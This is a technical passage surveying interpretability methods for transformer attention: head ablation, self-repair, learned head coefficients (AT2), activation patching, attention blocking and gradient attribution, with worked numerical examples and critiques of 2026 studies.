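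Huang chose the top five heads on half of the copying examples and measured their effect on the other half. All 144 heads ranked in nearly the same order on both halves (rank correlation 0.974). The five heads had a larger average effect than any of 1,000 random sets of five, and than any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers.

It is much less certain that the chosen heads matter for copying in particular. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27, even though the model cannot add. The difference between the effects on copying and addition was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads matched or exceeded it. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass this test, with a difference of 0.492 that no random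 set reached.

Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to all later layers. Using these effects to weight the maps for a copying task could therefore give much of the weight to heads that the model needs for any task. Huang accordingly claims only that the effect exceeds the controls, not that the five heads carry out the copying.

### What to put in the head's place

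Huang used only zero ablation and names mean and resample ablation as natural further checks. The choice of ablation method can reverse the ranking of heads, as it does for sink tokens. A fourth method, optimal ablation, replaces the head's output with the constant that does the least damage on average.

Two invented heads, each of which outputs a single number, illustrate how the options differ. Head A outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half. Head B outputs 0 on three quarters of the inputs and 4 on the rest. Suppose the damage equals the distance between the true output and its replacement.

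| Ablation | Replacement | Average damage, head A | Average damage, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | The head's average output (10 for A, 1 for B) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Resample | The head's output on a random input | 1 | 1.5 |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes A look ten times as important as B, because it removes the large constant that A adds on every input. Mean and resample ablation rank B first. For B, mean ablation does more damage than zero ablation, because it replaces B's output with the average of 1, a value that B never produces. Real heads can behave like B if they are idle on most inputs, attending to a sink whose value vector is close to zero.

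Optimal ablation can't do more average damage than zero or mean ablation on the inputs used to find the constant, since zero and the mean are both constants it could have used. This makes it the least likely of the three to exaggerate a head's importance by inserting an unusual value. But it requires a separate optimisation for every head, and the constant has to be tested on new inputs. The constant can also make a head look less important than it is. For example, if most of the correct answers in a test are "yes", the best constant may be one that pushes the model towards "yes".

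As with sink tokens, a map of which words shaped an answer should leave out a constant output like head A's, so mean, resample or optimal ablation is better here than zero ablation. The replacement should also depend on position, because a head's output at the first token may be very different from its output elsewhere.

### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement, the measured effect can be too small. In self-repair, later components respond to the loss of a head and make up for part of it, so that

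$$\text{measured effect} = \text{head's own contribution} - \text{increase in later contributions}$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer and a backup head in a later layer adds 0.1. When the first head is removed, the backup uses the same evidence and adds 1.7, which is 1.6 more than before. The measured effect is $2.0 - 1.6 = 0.4$, so the first head looks minor, although it supplied nearly all the support in the original run. An explanation of the original answer should therefore rely on the first head's map. The 0.4 is useful for predicting what happens after the head is removed.

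Some compensation comes from the normalisation steps rather than from a backup head. If removing a head shortens a token's vector by 10%, the next normalisation enlarges everything that remains by about 11%. An experimenter can block both kinds of compensation by holding the later components and the rescaling at their original values. This measures the head's direct effect on the output but leaves out its effect through later components.

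A small effect from ablation is hard to interpret. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, malicious instructions planted in a language model's input. They switched off six dominant heads at a time, chosen in several ways. The F1 score, about 0.91 with all heads active, fell by only 0.007 to 0.015. The researchers suspect that other parts of the network compensated, but did not test this.

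The evidence may also have been spread over many heads from the start, so nothing needed repairing, or the selection may have missed the heads that matter most. Removing six random heads for comparison would help test the selection, and freezing the later layers would show how much compensation took place.

### Important heads with uninformative maps

A head can matter a great deal even when its attention map looks uninteresting. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied copies of the Pythia language models saved at many points in training. They looked for the moment when a model first solved a task, such as repeating a string. They took one head's attention pattern from the copy just after that moment, inserted it into the copy just before, and measured how much the probability of the right token changed.

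Many of the heads with the largest effects, especially early in training, behaved like attention sinks. Baherwani and colleagues excluded every head whose attention to the first token had grown for all queries, and analysed the top 16 of the rest. This suited their goal of finding interpretable patterns, but it would bias a test of whether important heads have informative maps, because it removes the counterexamples in advance.

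A model can improve when a head learns to attend to the first token. One explanation is that the head adds noise when it spreads its attention evenly, and using the first token as an attention sink stops this. The change would then have a large effect because it removes the noise. The experiment replaced attention patterns and did not zero any heads, so it doesn't show that zeroing these heads in the finished model would do much harm.

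The finding is still a warning against combining head weights with sink removal. If a head with nearly all its attention on the sink gets a large weight, rescaling its map after the sink is removed lets tiny and possibly meaningless differences between the remaining tokens dominate the result. Removing the sink without rescaling avoids this.

The important heads also vary from one input to the next. For the largest model, Pythia-410M, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different samples of the same copying task. On average, the heads shared by two samples made up 23% of all the heads on either list, compared with 5% expected by chance. Some of the variation may come from using different points in training, because the models learned different samples at different times. Huang's very stable ranking comes from averages over 100 examples, which can hide this kind of variation.

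### The case for head ablation

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call head ablation the strongest available way to validate explanations of a model's mechanism. They argue that attention maps show only correlations, whereas removing a head tests what the model does without it. If performance falls, they reason, the head must have been contributing. They accept that ablation can create unusual activations, that backup heads can mask an effect, and that one head may serve several functions.

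Work on pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights so that it needs fewer resources to run, gives this view some support. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored each head by how much the loss on several hundred reasoning problems rose when they zeroed its output, correctly, before the output matrix. They then protected the weights of high-scoring heads. With 20% of its weights deleted this way, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% under Wanda, a standard pruning method that uses the size of weights and activations. Wanda did better on school mathematics problems, with 72.1% against 65.4% for head ablation.

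Head scores are therefore useful, though how useful depends on the task. They can also be unstable. Sheth and colleagues found that removing a head sometimes caused a huge rise in loss on a few examples, so they split the problems into several groups and used the median of the groups' results. Their scores describe a head's importance across many problems, while a map is usually meant to explain one answer.

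Kadem and Zheng are right that ablation is better evidence of a head's importance than the appearance of its map. They also infer a head's contribution from the damage caused by ablating it, which is less secure because some of that damage may come from the unusual activations that ablation produces. Even a perfect measure of a head's importance would not show which tokens in its map mattered.

### Learning head weights by removing tokens

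Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore remove tokens instead of heads. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), treats each head's attention as a separate feature and uses random ablations to learn a coefficient $\theta_h$ for how much to rely on it. The score for source $s$ is $\sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$, where $A_h(s)$ is, as before, head $h$'s attention on $s$, averaged over the answer's tokens.

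For each training text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide a random selection of source tokens from every head in every layer, so that each token has an even chance of staying visible. Let $v_s$ be 1 if source $s$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $p(v)$ be the resulting probability of the original answer. The prediction for that selection is the sum of the visible sources' scores:

$$\hat f_\theta(v) = \sum_s v_s \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

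Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the Pearson correlation between $\hat f_\theta(v)$ and $\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}$. The logarithm spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, which suits a prediction made by adding up scores. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaged attention, and uses 2,000 texts with 32 random selections each. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards a new answer requires no ablations. Correlation ignores scale, so the scores give the relative effects of sources, not the actual fall in probability.

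A large coefficient means that the head's attention helps to predict which tokens matter, not that the head is important to the model. Suppose one head supplies the evidence for an answer but has most of its attention on a sink, while another contributes almost nothing but attends to exactly the words that the model uses. AT2 would give the second head the larger coefficient, which would be the right choice for a map of the words, whereas head ablation would rank the first head higher.

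Fixed coefficients can work even when different inputs rely on different heads, because the attention itself changes with the input. An idle head typically puts most of its attention on the start token. If the sources are the sentences of a supplied article, they do not include the start token, and AT2 does not rescale the remaining attention, so the idle head adds little to any sentence's score.

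Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with averaged attention, the size of the gradient at each token, and a model fitted separately to each answer with 32 to 256 ablations. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and on questions about supplied texts, with 400 examples per dataset. They also tested how well AT2 traces a reasoning model's final answer back to its earlier reasoning. They measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

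AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients throughout, and about as well as the per-answer model with many ablations. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. The gradient comparison is limited because it used only the gradient's magnitude, which doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the answer.

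Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to keep only the highest-scoring passages for questions that require information from two of them. The model then answered better than it did with all the passages, and better than with passages selected by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per answer. This shows that the scores are useful, but a faithful map would also give a high score to an irrelevant passage that had misled the model.

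### An extension to image regions

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to vision-language models that write out long chains of reasoning. They group an image's tokens into 16 to 128 regions with similar features, such as an object or a block of text. At each reasoning step, they average each head's attention over each region and combine the heads with learned coefficients. Training again uses 2,000 examples with 32 random selections each and takes about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

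The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task. AttnLRP passes the output's score backwards through the layers by fixed rules, and token activation maps use the model's intermediate activations.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
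| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The learned coefficients turn a poor map into one that matches the best of the slower methods and takes roughly as much compute as averaged attention. The results for three other models are similar. Random scores have an LDS of 0.31, probably because of subset size, as with the uniform map. The LDS of averaged attention is only 0.09 higher, which is barely better than chance.

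The coefficients transfer less well to new kinds of task. Coefficients learned on mathematics problems had an LDS of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for coefficients learned on documents. AttnLRP, which needs no training, did better than transferred coefficients in 19 of the 20 combinations of training and test task, and tied in the other. Training on a mixture of all five tasks removed the gap, but then no test task was new.

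Failed reasoning poses a similar problem. Kang and colleagues trained only on examples where the model's final answer was correct. When the model was heading for a wrong answer, predicted effects matched actual effects less closely after about a fifth of the reasoning. They treat this as an early sign of failure, but it also means the map is less reliable when people are most likely to want an explanation. The one-sided training data may be the cause of the worse match.

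Kang and colleagues also found that the pattern of region scores moved about twice as far from step to step in failed chains of reasoning as in successful ones. They conclude that the model kept changing which regions it relied on. Noisier estimates on failed chains would produce the same result, so measuring the actual ablation effects along some of those chains would be a useful check.

### A map fitted to its own test

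Cohen-Wang and colleagues train AT2 on the effects of hiding tokens, then judge it by how well it predicts those effects. They say that ablations serve as ground truth for both. Their tests on new texts show that the coefficients don't merely fit the training examples, but the coefficients may still reflect side effects of the method used to hide tokens.

One such side effect is the surge in the remaining attention weights. If this surge changes the answer, the fitted coefficients will reflect that change as well as the loss of evidence. Averaged attention and gradients are not fitted to it, so the comparison favours AT2. A fairer test would replace words with others that fit the context, without refitting the coefficients. If AT2's lead over averaged attention shrank sharply in that test, part of the lead must have come from the masking.

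Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested AT2 against a reference it was not fitted to. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They measured the share of the total score that fell on the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. The table's last column gives the share those parts would get if every token had the same score.

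| Model | Length in tokens | AT2 | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 21.2% | 7.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,000 | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 20.4% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 1,000 | 21.8% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

They conclude that AT2 and the other existing methods break down on long texts, while their own method did much better (for example, 45.3% and 15.4% on Mistral-7B). AT2's share does fall sharply in absolute terms, but it improves relative to equal scores. On Mistral-7B, AT2's share is about 2.8 times that of equal scores at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000.

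A low share doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in the password sentence scores 10 and each of 10,000 irrelevant tokens scores 0.1. Every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one, but the relevant ones hold only 17% of the total. AT2's training would hardly correct this, because if the 20 tokens alone determined the answer, equally and additively, the predictions for random selections would still correlate with the true effects at about 0.98. The rival method includes a penalty that concentrates scores on a few tokens, which this test rewards.

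The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer. That is true of its content, but a model may still rely on the text in other ways, such as using one of its tokens as a sink. An example map for AT2 shows considerable scores on function words and punctuation in the irrelevant text. Removing those tokens and measuring the effect would show whether the scores were mistakes.

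In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the ranking more directly. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long texts and measured how often the model still answered questions correctly. With half the tokens gone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% with AT2's ranking and 59.0% with their own. With 90% gone, it scored 46.3% with AT2's ranking, 52.6% with theirs and 35.4% with a ranking by gradient size. AT2 was the best of the existing methods in this experiment, which was run by researchers with a competing method. This suggests that its ranking captures more than the quirks of its own training, although the experiment measured whether the model answered correctly, not whether it kept its original answer.

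Learned coefficients also allow a fairer comparison of corrected and raw maps. An experimenter could fit one set of coefficients to the raw maps and another to the value-weighted maps, using the same texts and random selections, then compare the results on new texts with a different kind of removal. If the value-weighted maps still did better, the value vectors would be adding something that reweighting whole heads cannot supply. If their advantage disappeared, better head weights would be enough to explain it, and might also explain part of the advantage that Cunningham and Muça Cirone found.

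## What do activation patching and blocked attention add?

Activation patching and attention blocking are more selective than ablating a head, which gives one number for everything the head does, or hiding a token from every head, which cuts all of the token's paths to the output at once. Patching replaces one activation with its value from another prompt, so it can follow a single piece of information through the model. Blocking stops one token from attending to another, so it acts on the same query-key pairs that an attention map scores. But both methods involve choices that can change which tokens look important.

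### Patching in three runs

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the answer is "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", where it is "Rome". The first prompt is the clean one and the second is the corrupted one. The experimenter then runs the model three times:

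1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as a head's output or the vector at one token, with the value saved in the first run.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring this with the logit difference (LD), which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The normalised effect is

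$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5.

The experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, by inserting an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measuring how far the logit difference falls. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The results can be completely different, as two simple cases show:

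| How the answer depends on components A and B | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

The second case also arises when a text states the same fact twice. Noising gives each statement a low score and denoising gives each a high one, so a map that highlights both would do badly when tested against noising and well against denoising. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising.

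The result of a patching test also depends on which layer is patched. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer detects the pair. Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because the saved value already reflects both words. Patching at that layer would therefore attribute information that came from "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A late-layer attention map has the same problem, so a map and a patching test from the same layer could agree and both be wrong about which input words mattered.

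### Corrupted prompts and metrics

Some researchers add random noise to the landmark's word vectors instead of replacing the landmark with another one. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They patched the outputs of the feed-forward networks, five layers at a time, and divided the total effect at the last token of the subject's name by the total effect at the middle tokens of the name.

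| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Add noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token matters more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less when measured by logit difference. An attention map that ranked the last token first would therefore agree with the probability results and contradict the logit difference results, even though the model and the facts are the same.

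Noise is a particularly poor choice for testing attention maps because it disturbs the attention weights. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. On the original sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

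The heads that patching finds also depend on which word the experimenter corrupts. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every variant of the method. Because each corruption traces different information, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of corrupted prompt for multiple-choice questions, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content.

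Zhang and Nanda advise against probability as the metric because it can miss components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. In one of their tests, the corrupted prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head known to reduce the preference for the right name had an effect of −0.022, too small to stand out from the other heads, but it was detectable with logit difference.

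*How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that the logit difference also has a flaw. A patch that merely damages the model makes it less confident in the wrong answer, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had restored the right one. In the Paris and Rome example, a patch that left the model with no preference between the two would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0. This is a normalised effect of 0.33, even though the patch supplied no information about Paris. Recording the log-probability of each answer separately reveals this problem.

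Later studies have added controls and finer measurements. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserts random activations as a control, though on only 32 mathematics problems. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) patches vision-language models in both directions, mixing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the other run's activation into the current one. It also notes that a word's vector can differ between two runs with the same text because the word attends to different images. Patching at an unchanged word can therefore have an effect that comes from the image.

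Results from patching may not carry over to ablation either. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based attribution methods that did well when judged by patching did much worse when judged by zero ablation.

### Cutting the link between two tokens

Attention blocking needs no second prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it, under the name attention knockout, to find out when facts reach the end of a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by". For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They blocked this attention in all heads of nine neighbouring layers at once in GPT-2 XL, and five in GPT-J.

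Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject later. An attention map averaged over all layers would not show this order.

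To compare a map with these results, the experimenter has to sum the map over the same heads, layers and tokens that the intervention blocked. Adding up effects from separate layers isn't a safe substitute for measuring their combined effect. When Zhang and Nanda patched neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects, and blocking could behave similarly.

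A small effect from blocking does not prove that the token is unimportant either. If an intermediate word has already copied information about the subject, the last token can get it from there. Blocking tests only the direct link in the chosen layers, which is the link the map describes.

### How blocking changes the other weights

The usual way to block a link is to set its score to minus infinity before the softmax. As *AtMan* points out, a score of zero still leaves a positive weight, because $e^0$ is 1. Changing a score of −3 to zero would even make the link about 20 times stronger before normalisation.

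*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that blocking before the softmax is equivalent to zeroing the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ afterwards and then dividing the remaining weights by $1-\alpha_{ij}$. Blocking a weight of 0.70 therefore multiplies the others by $1/0.30 = 3.33$, while blocking a weight of 0.05 multiplies them by $1/0.95$, or about 1.05. The head's output changes by the same amount as when a token is hidden, but here it helps to split that change into two parts:

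$$\Delta o_i = -\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j + \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\left(o_i - \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\right)$$

Blocking attention to a token before the softmax removes that token's contribution and increases the other tokens' contributions. Zeroing the token's weight after the softmax, without rescaling, only removes its contribution.

Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.70 and a projected value vector of zero, so it adds nothing to the output. Blocking it before the softmax multiplies the output by 3.33, a change of 2.33 times the original length. Another token has a weight of only 0.05 but supplies 30% of the output. Blocking that token shrinks the output by about 26%, because the other weights grow and make up for a little of the loss. Blocking thus makes the sink look almost nine times as important as the other token. Zeroing each weight after the softmax instead changes the output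 by 0% for the sink and 30% for the other token.

The model may still need the sink, but this large effect doesn't show that the sink supplied any information. Raw attention also has an advantage in this test, because blocking the tokens with the largest weights increases the other weights the most. Blocking a whole sentence has a similar effect even without a sink. If its tokens hold half of the attention, the remaining weights double.

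Zeroing weights after the softmax is not neutral either, because the remaining weights no longer add up to one. Serrano and Smith avoided this by rescaling them. It is safest to measure the effects of both blocking before the softmax and zeroing after it. If blocking has a large effect and zeroing has almost none, the effect of blocking comes mainly from the growth of the other weights.

Blocking other links in the same layers for comparison also helps, because it controls for general damage to those layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between named options, blocks several kinds of link this way, including links from an option's marker to its description and from the marker to the question. To control for the growth of the remaining attention weights as well, the comparison links would need to have weights similar to those of the links being tested.

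Blocking can also change attention in later layers. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) prevents a similar side effect when ablating heads by recording all the attention weights in a normal run and reusing them in the run with the ablated head. The ablation can then change the values in later layers but not the attention weights. The results were similar with and without this step. The same approach would work for blocked links, with the blocked weight set to zero and the others kept as recorded.

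### Replacing what a link carries

Blocking attention can locate a route through the model, but not what information the route carries. Darade and Thorat (2026) tested both on a small arithmetic task in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained three ten-layer transformers to convert a number $N$ to base $B$ and report the digit at position $D$. For example, 100 in base 8 is 144, so the answer for position 2 is 1. In the test prompts, $D$ comes last, immediately before the output positions, so no other part of the prompt can pass it on.

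They first blocked attention from the output positions to $D$, before the softmax, in different sets of layers. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

The models depend most on attention to $D$ in layer 1. When only the first two layers could read $D$, accuracy was still 91.0%, but it fell to 35.1% when layer 1 was also blocked. Later layers can partly replace the early ones, since accuracy was 73.1% when only layers 2 to 9 could read $D$. Testing a single layer could therefore make the route look less important than it is.

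Darade and Thorat then left the route open but replaced the keys and values at the position of $D$ with those from another prompt, called the donor. Only the output positions could attend to the replacements. When the donor had a different $D$ but the same $N$ and $B$, replacing the keys and values in every layer changed the answer to the donor's in 99.8% of cases. When the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the models kept their original answers every time. Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.6% of cases on average, with a range of 42.7% to 81.1% across the three models.

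So the route carries $D$ and apparently nothing about $N$ or $B$ that affects the answer. Blocking alone could not have shown this, or even ruled out that accuracy fell because the other attention weights grew. The result is more surprising because the vectors at $D$ do contain information about $N$ and $B$. A simple linear model could use those vectors to predict $N/B^D$, a step in the standard calculation, almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$). The output positions did not use that information, at least not through this route.

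Darade and Thorat replaced keys and values together, so their experiment does not separate the effect of the donor's keys, which determine how much attention the position gets, from the effect of its values, which determine what the position supplies. Replacing only the values, with the attention weights held fixed, would test the content alone. Separating the two effects is essential for comparing raw and value-weighted maps, because raw maps contain no information about the values.

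### Multiplying attention by a patching effect

Patching can also be part of the corrected map. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to study how a language model continues a sequence of numbers. In the clean prompts, the differences between successive numbers start to repeat partway through, so the model can work out the next number by finding the right earlier difference and adding it to the last number. The corrupted prompt is a row of 100s.

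For each head, they copied its output at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run. The head's effect $\lambda$ is the rise in the probability of 100 plus the right difference. They then multiplied this effect by the head's value-weighted attention to each token $t$ and averaged over $N$ sequences:

$$\text{TI}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\,\alpha_{n,t}\,\|v_{n,t}\|$$

The formula uses the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied, so it may give a high score to a vector that the output matrix then shrinks. It also does not specify how to combine the heads. On 100 sequences that the model continued correctly, the top five tokens included the last number, the start of the repeat and the position that holds the difference to be added.

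A person would need these tokens to solve the task, which makes the score plausible but not necessarily faithful. One of the other experiments supports part of the result. Chowdhury and colleagues patched the vectors of individual tokens and, from layer 14 onwards, found a sharp effect at the position with the right difference. However, they also gave the last token its queries from the clean run, which already encode where to attend. The start of the repeat may have helped to form those queries, so this test cannot show whether its high score is faithful. They did not patch the last number.

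Chowdhury and colleagues also swapped the keys of two high-scoring tokens and kept the values in place, which should redirect attention from the right difference to a wrong one. The corresponding wrong answer became more likely and the right answer less likely, but the right answer remained the more likely of the two. They infer that the values also identify the right difference. Alternatively, earlier layers may already have passed that difference on by another route.

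Patching the same heads again would not validate the score, because the score already uses that measurement as $\lambda$. Neither $\lambda$ nor a head's ablation effect can show which token mattered. For example, if a head has an effect of 0.3 and gives token $a$ five times the value-weighted attention of token $b$, the score ranks $a$ far above $b$. But if $a$ contributes exactly the same vector in the clean and corrupted runs, the whole effect must come from the other tokens.

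An appropriate test would patch the tokens' contributions separately. The difference between a head's clean and corrupted outputs is exactly

$$o^{\text{clean}} - o^{\text{corrupted}} = \sum_t \left(\alpha_t^{\text{clean}}\tilde v_t^{\text{clean}} - \alpha_t^{\text{corrupted}}\tilde v_t^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

The experimenter could take new sequences and a different kind of corrupted prompt, add one term of this sum at a time to the head's output in the corrupted run, and measure the effect on the answer. They should test value-weighted attention without $\lambda$ in the same way. If it predicted the effects just as well, multiplying by the patching effect would add nothing.

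### What the two prompts share

Patching measures only the effect of what differs between two prompts. For example, the clean prompt might be "Anna has the key. Ben has the map. The key is with", and the corrupted prompt might end in "The map is with" instead, which changes the answer from "Anna" to "Ben". In a decoder, no token can attend to later ones, so every vector before the changed word is identical in both runs. Patching the vector at "Anna" therefore has exactly zero effect, although the model cannot answer correctly without that name. A map that highlights "Anna" would be right but would fail this test. If the corrupted prompt swapped the two names instead, patching could show that "Anna" matters.

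A start token at the beginning of every prompt comes before any difference between the prompts, so its patching effect in a decoder is always zero. Lowering a start-token sink in the map will therefore tend to improve agreement with patching, even if the rest of the correction is wrong. The control is again the raw map with only the sink removed, and a more elaborate correction has to outperform it.

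The same limit applies to any activation with a large constant part. Patching leaves that part in place, as mean ablation does, while zero ablation removes it.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, show how large the discrepancy can be in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The model's start token attracts a lot of attention and has a short value vector. They measured how much three interventions on this token changed the planned actions in 15 starting situations. They also counted the robot's successes in 250 simulated trials, where it succeeded 107 times without any intervention.

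| Intervention on the start token | Median change in actions | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero, keep the weights | 0.238 | 140 |
| Block it before the softmax | 0.036 | 116 |
| Use its value from another situation | 0.003 | 107 |

Zeroing the token's value changes the robot's actions about 80 times as much as patching does, so patching alone makes the token look irrelevant. The value affects what the robot does, but it is nearly the same in every situation, so swapping in the value from another situation changes little. Blocking attention to the token has a smaller effect than zeroing here, possibly because the other attention weights grow and make up for part of the loss. The robot also did better without the value, so a large effect does not always mean that a token helps. Zheng and colleagues saw a smaller improvement in a second run, and they report the gain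 only for this version of the model.

To test a map by patching, an experimenter therefore needs several corrupted prompts, chosen so that each token under test changes in at least one of them. Tokens that never change show zero effect because of the choice of prompts, so the experimenter has to leave them out of the score or test them by ablation.

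## When can gradients stand in for interventions?

Patching and blocking need a separate run of the model for every activation or link they test. In a decoder with 32 layers of 32 heads, a text of 500 tokens has about 128 million links between tokens, far too many to block one by one. Gradients estimate the effect of every link at once. These estimates are often good enough to choose which components to test, but they can miss decisive attention weights, and they are a poor check on maps that already contain gradients.

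### From derivatives to estimated effects

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the derivative of one output with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. To estimate the effect of a large change, the experimenter multiplies the derivative by the size of the change. If $y$ is the output, such as a logit difference, and $x_j$ is the vector of input token $j$, then gradient times input is

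$$x_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}$$

This estimates how far $y$ would fall if $x_j$ were zero, and it is exact if $y$ changes linearly along the way. Integrated Gradients replaces the single derivative with an average along the straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{x'+t(x-x')}dt$$

The token scores add up to the difference between the outputs on the two inputs. In practice, one averages the gradients at $T$ points on the path. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradients at the midpoints of the steps, so the error shrinks as $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$.

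Attribution patching applies the same idea to activation patching. If an activation is $a$ in the original run and $a'$ in the run that supplies the replacement, the estimated effect of patching it is

$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching gives a first-order estimate, because it keeps only the linear term of the true effect. It scores every activation for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas exact patching needs one forward pass per activation (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

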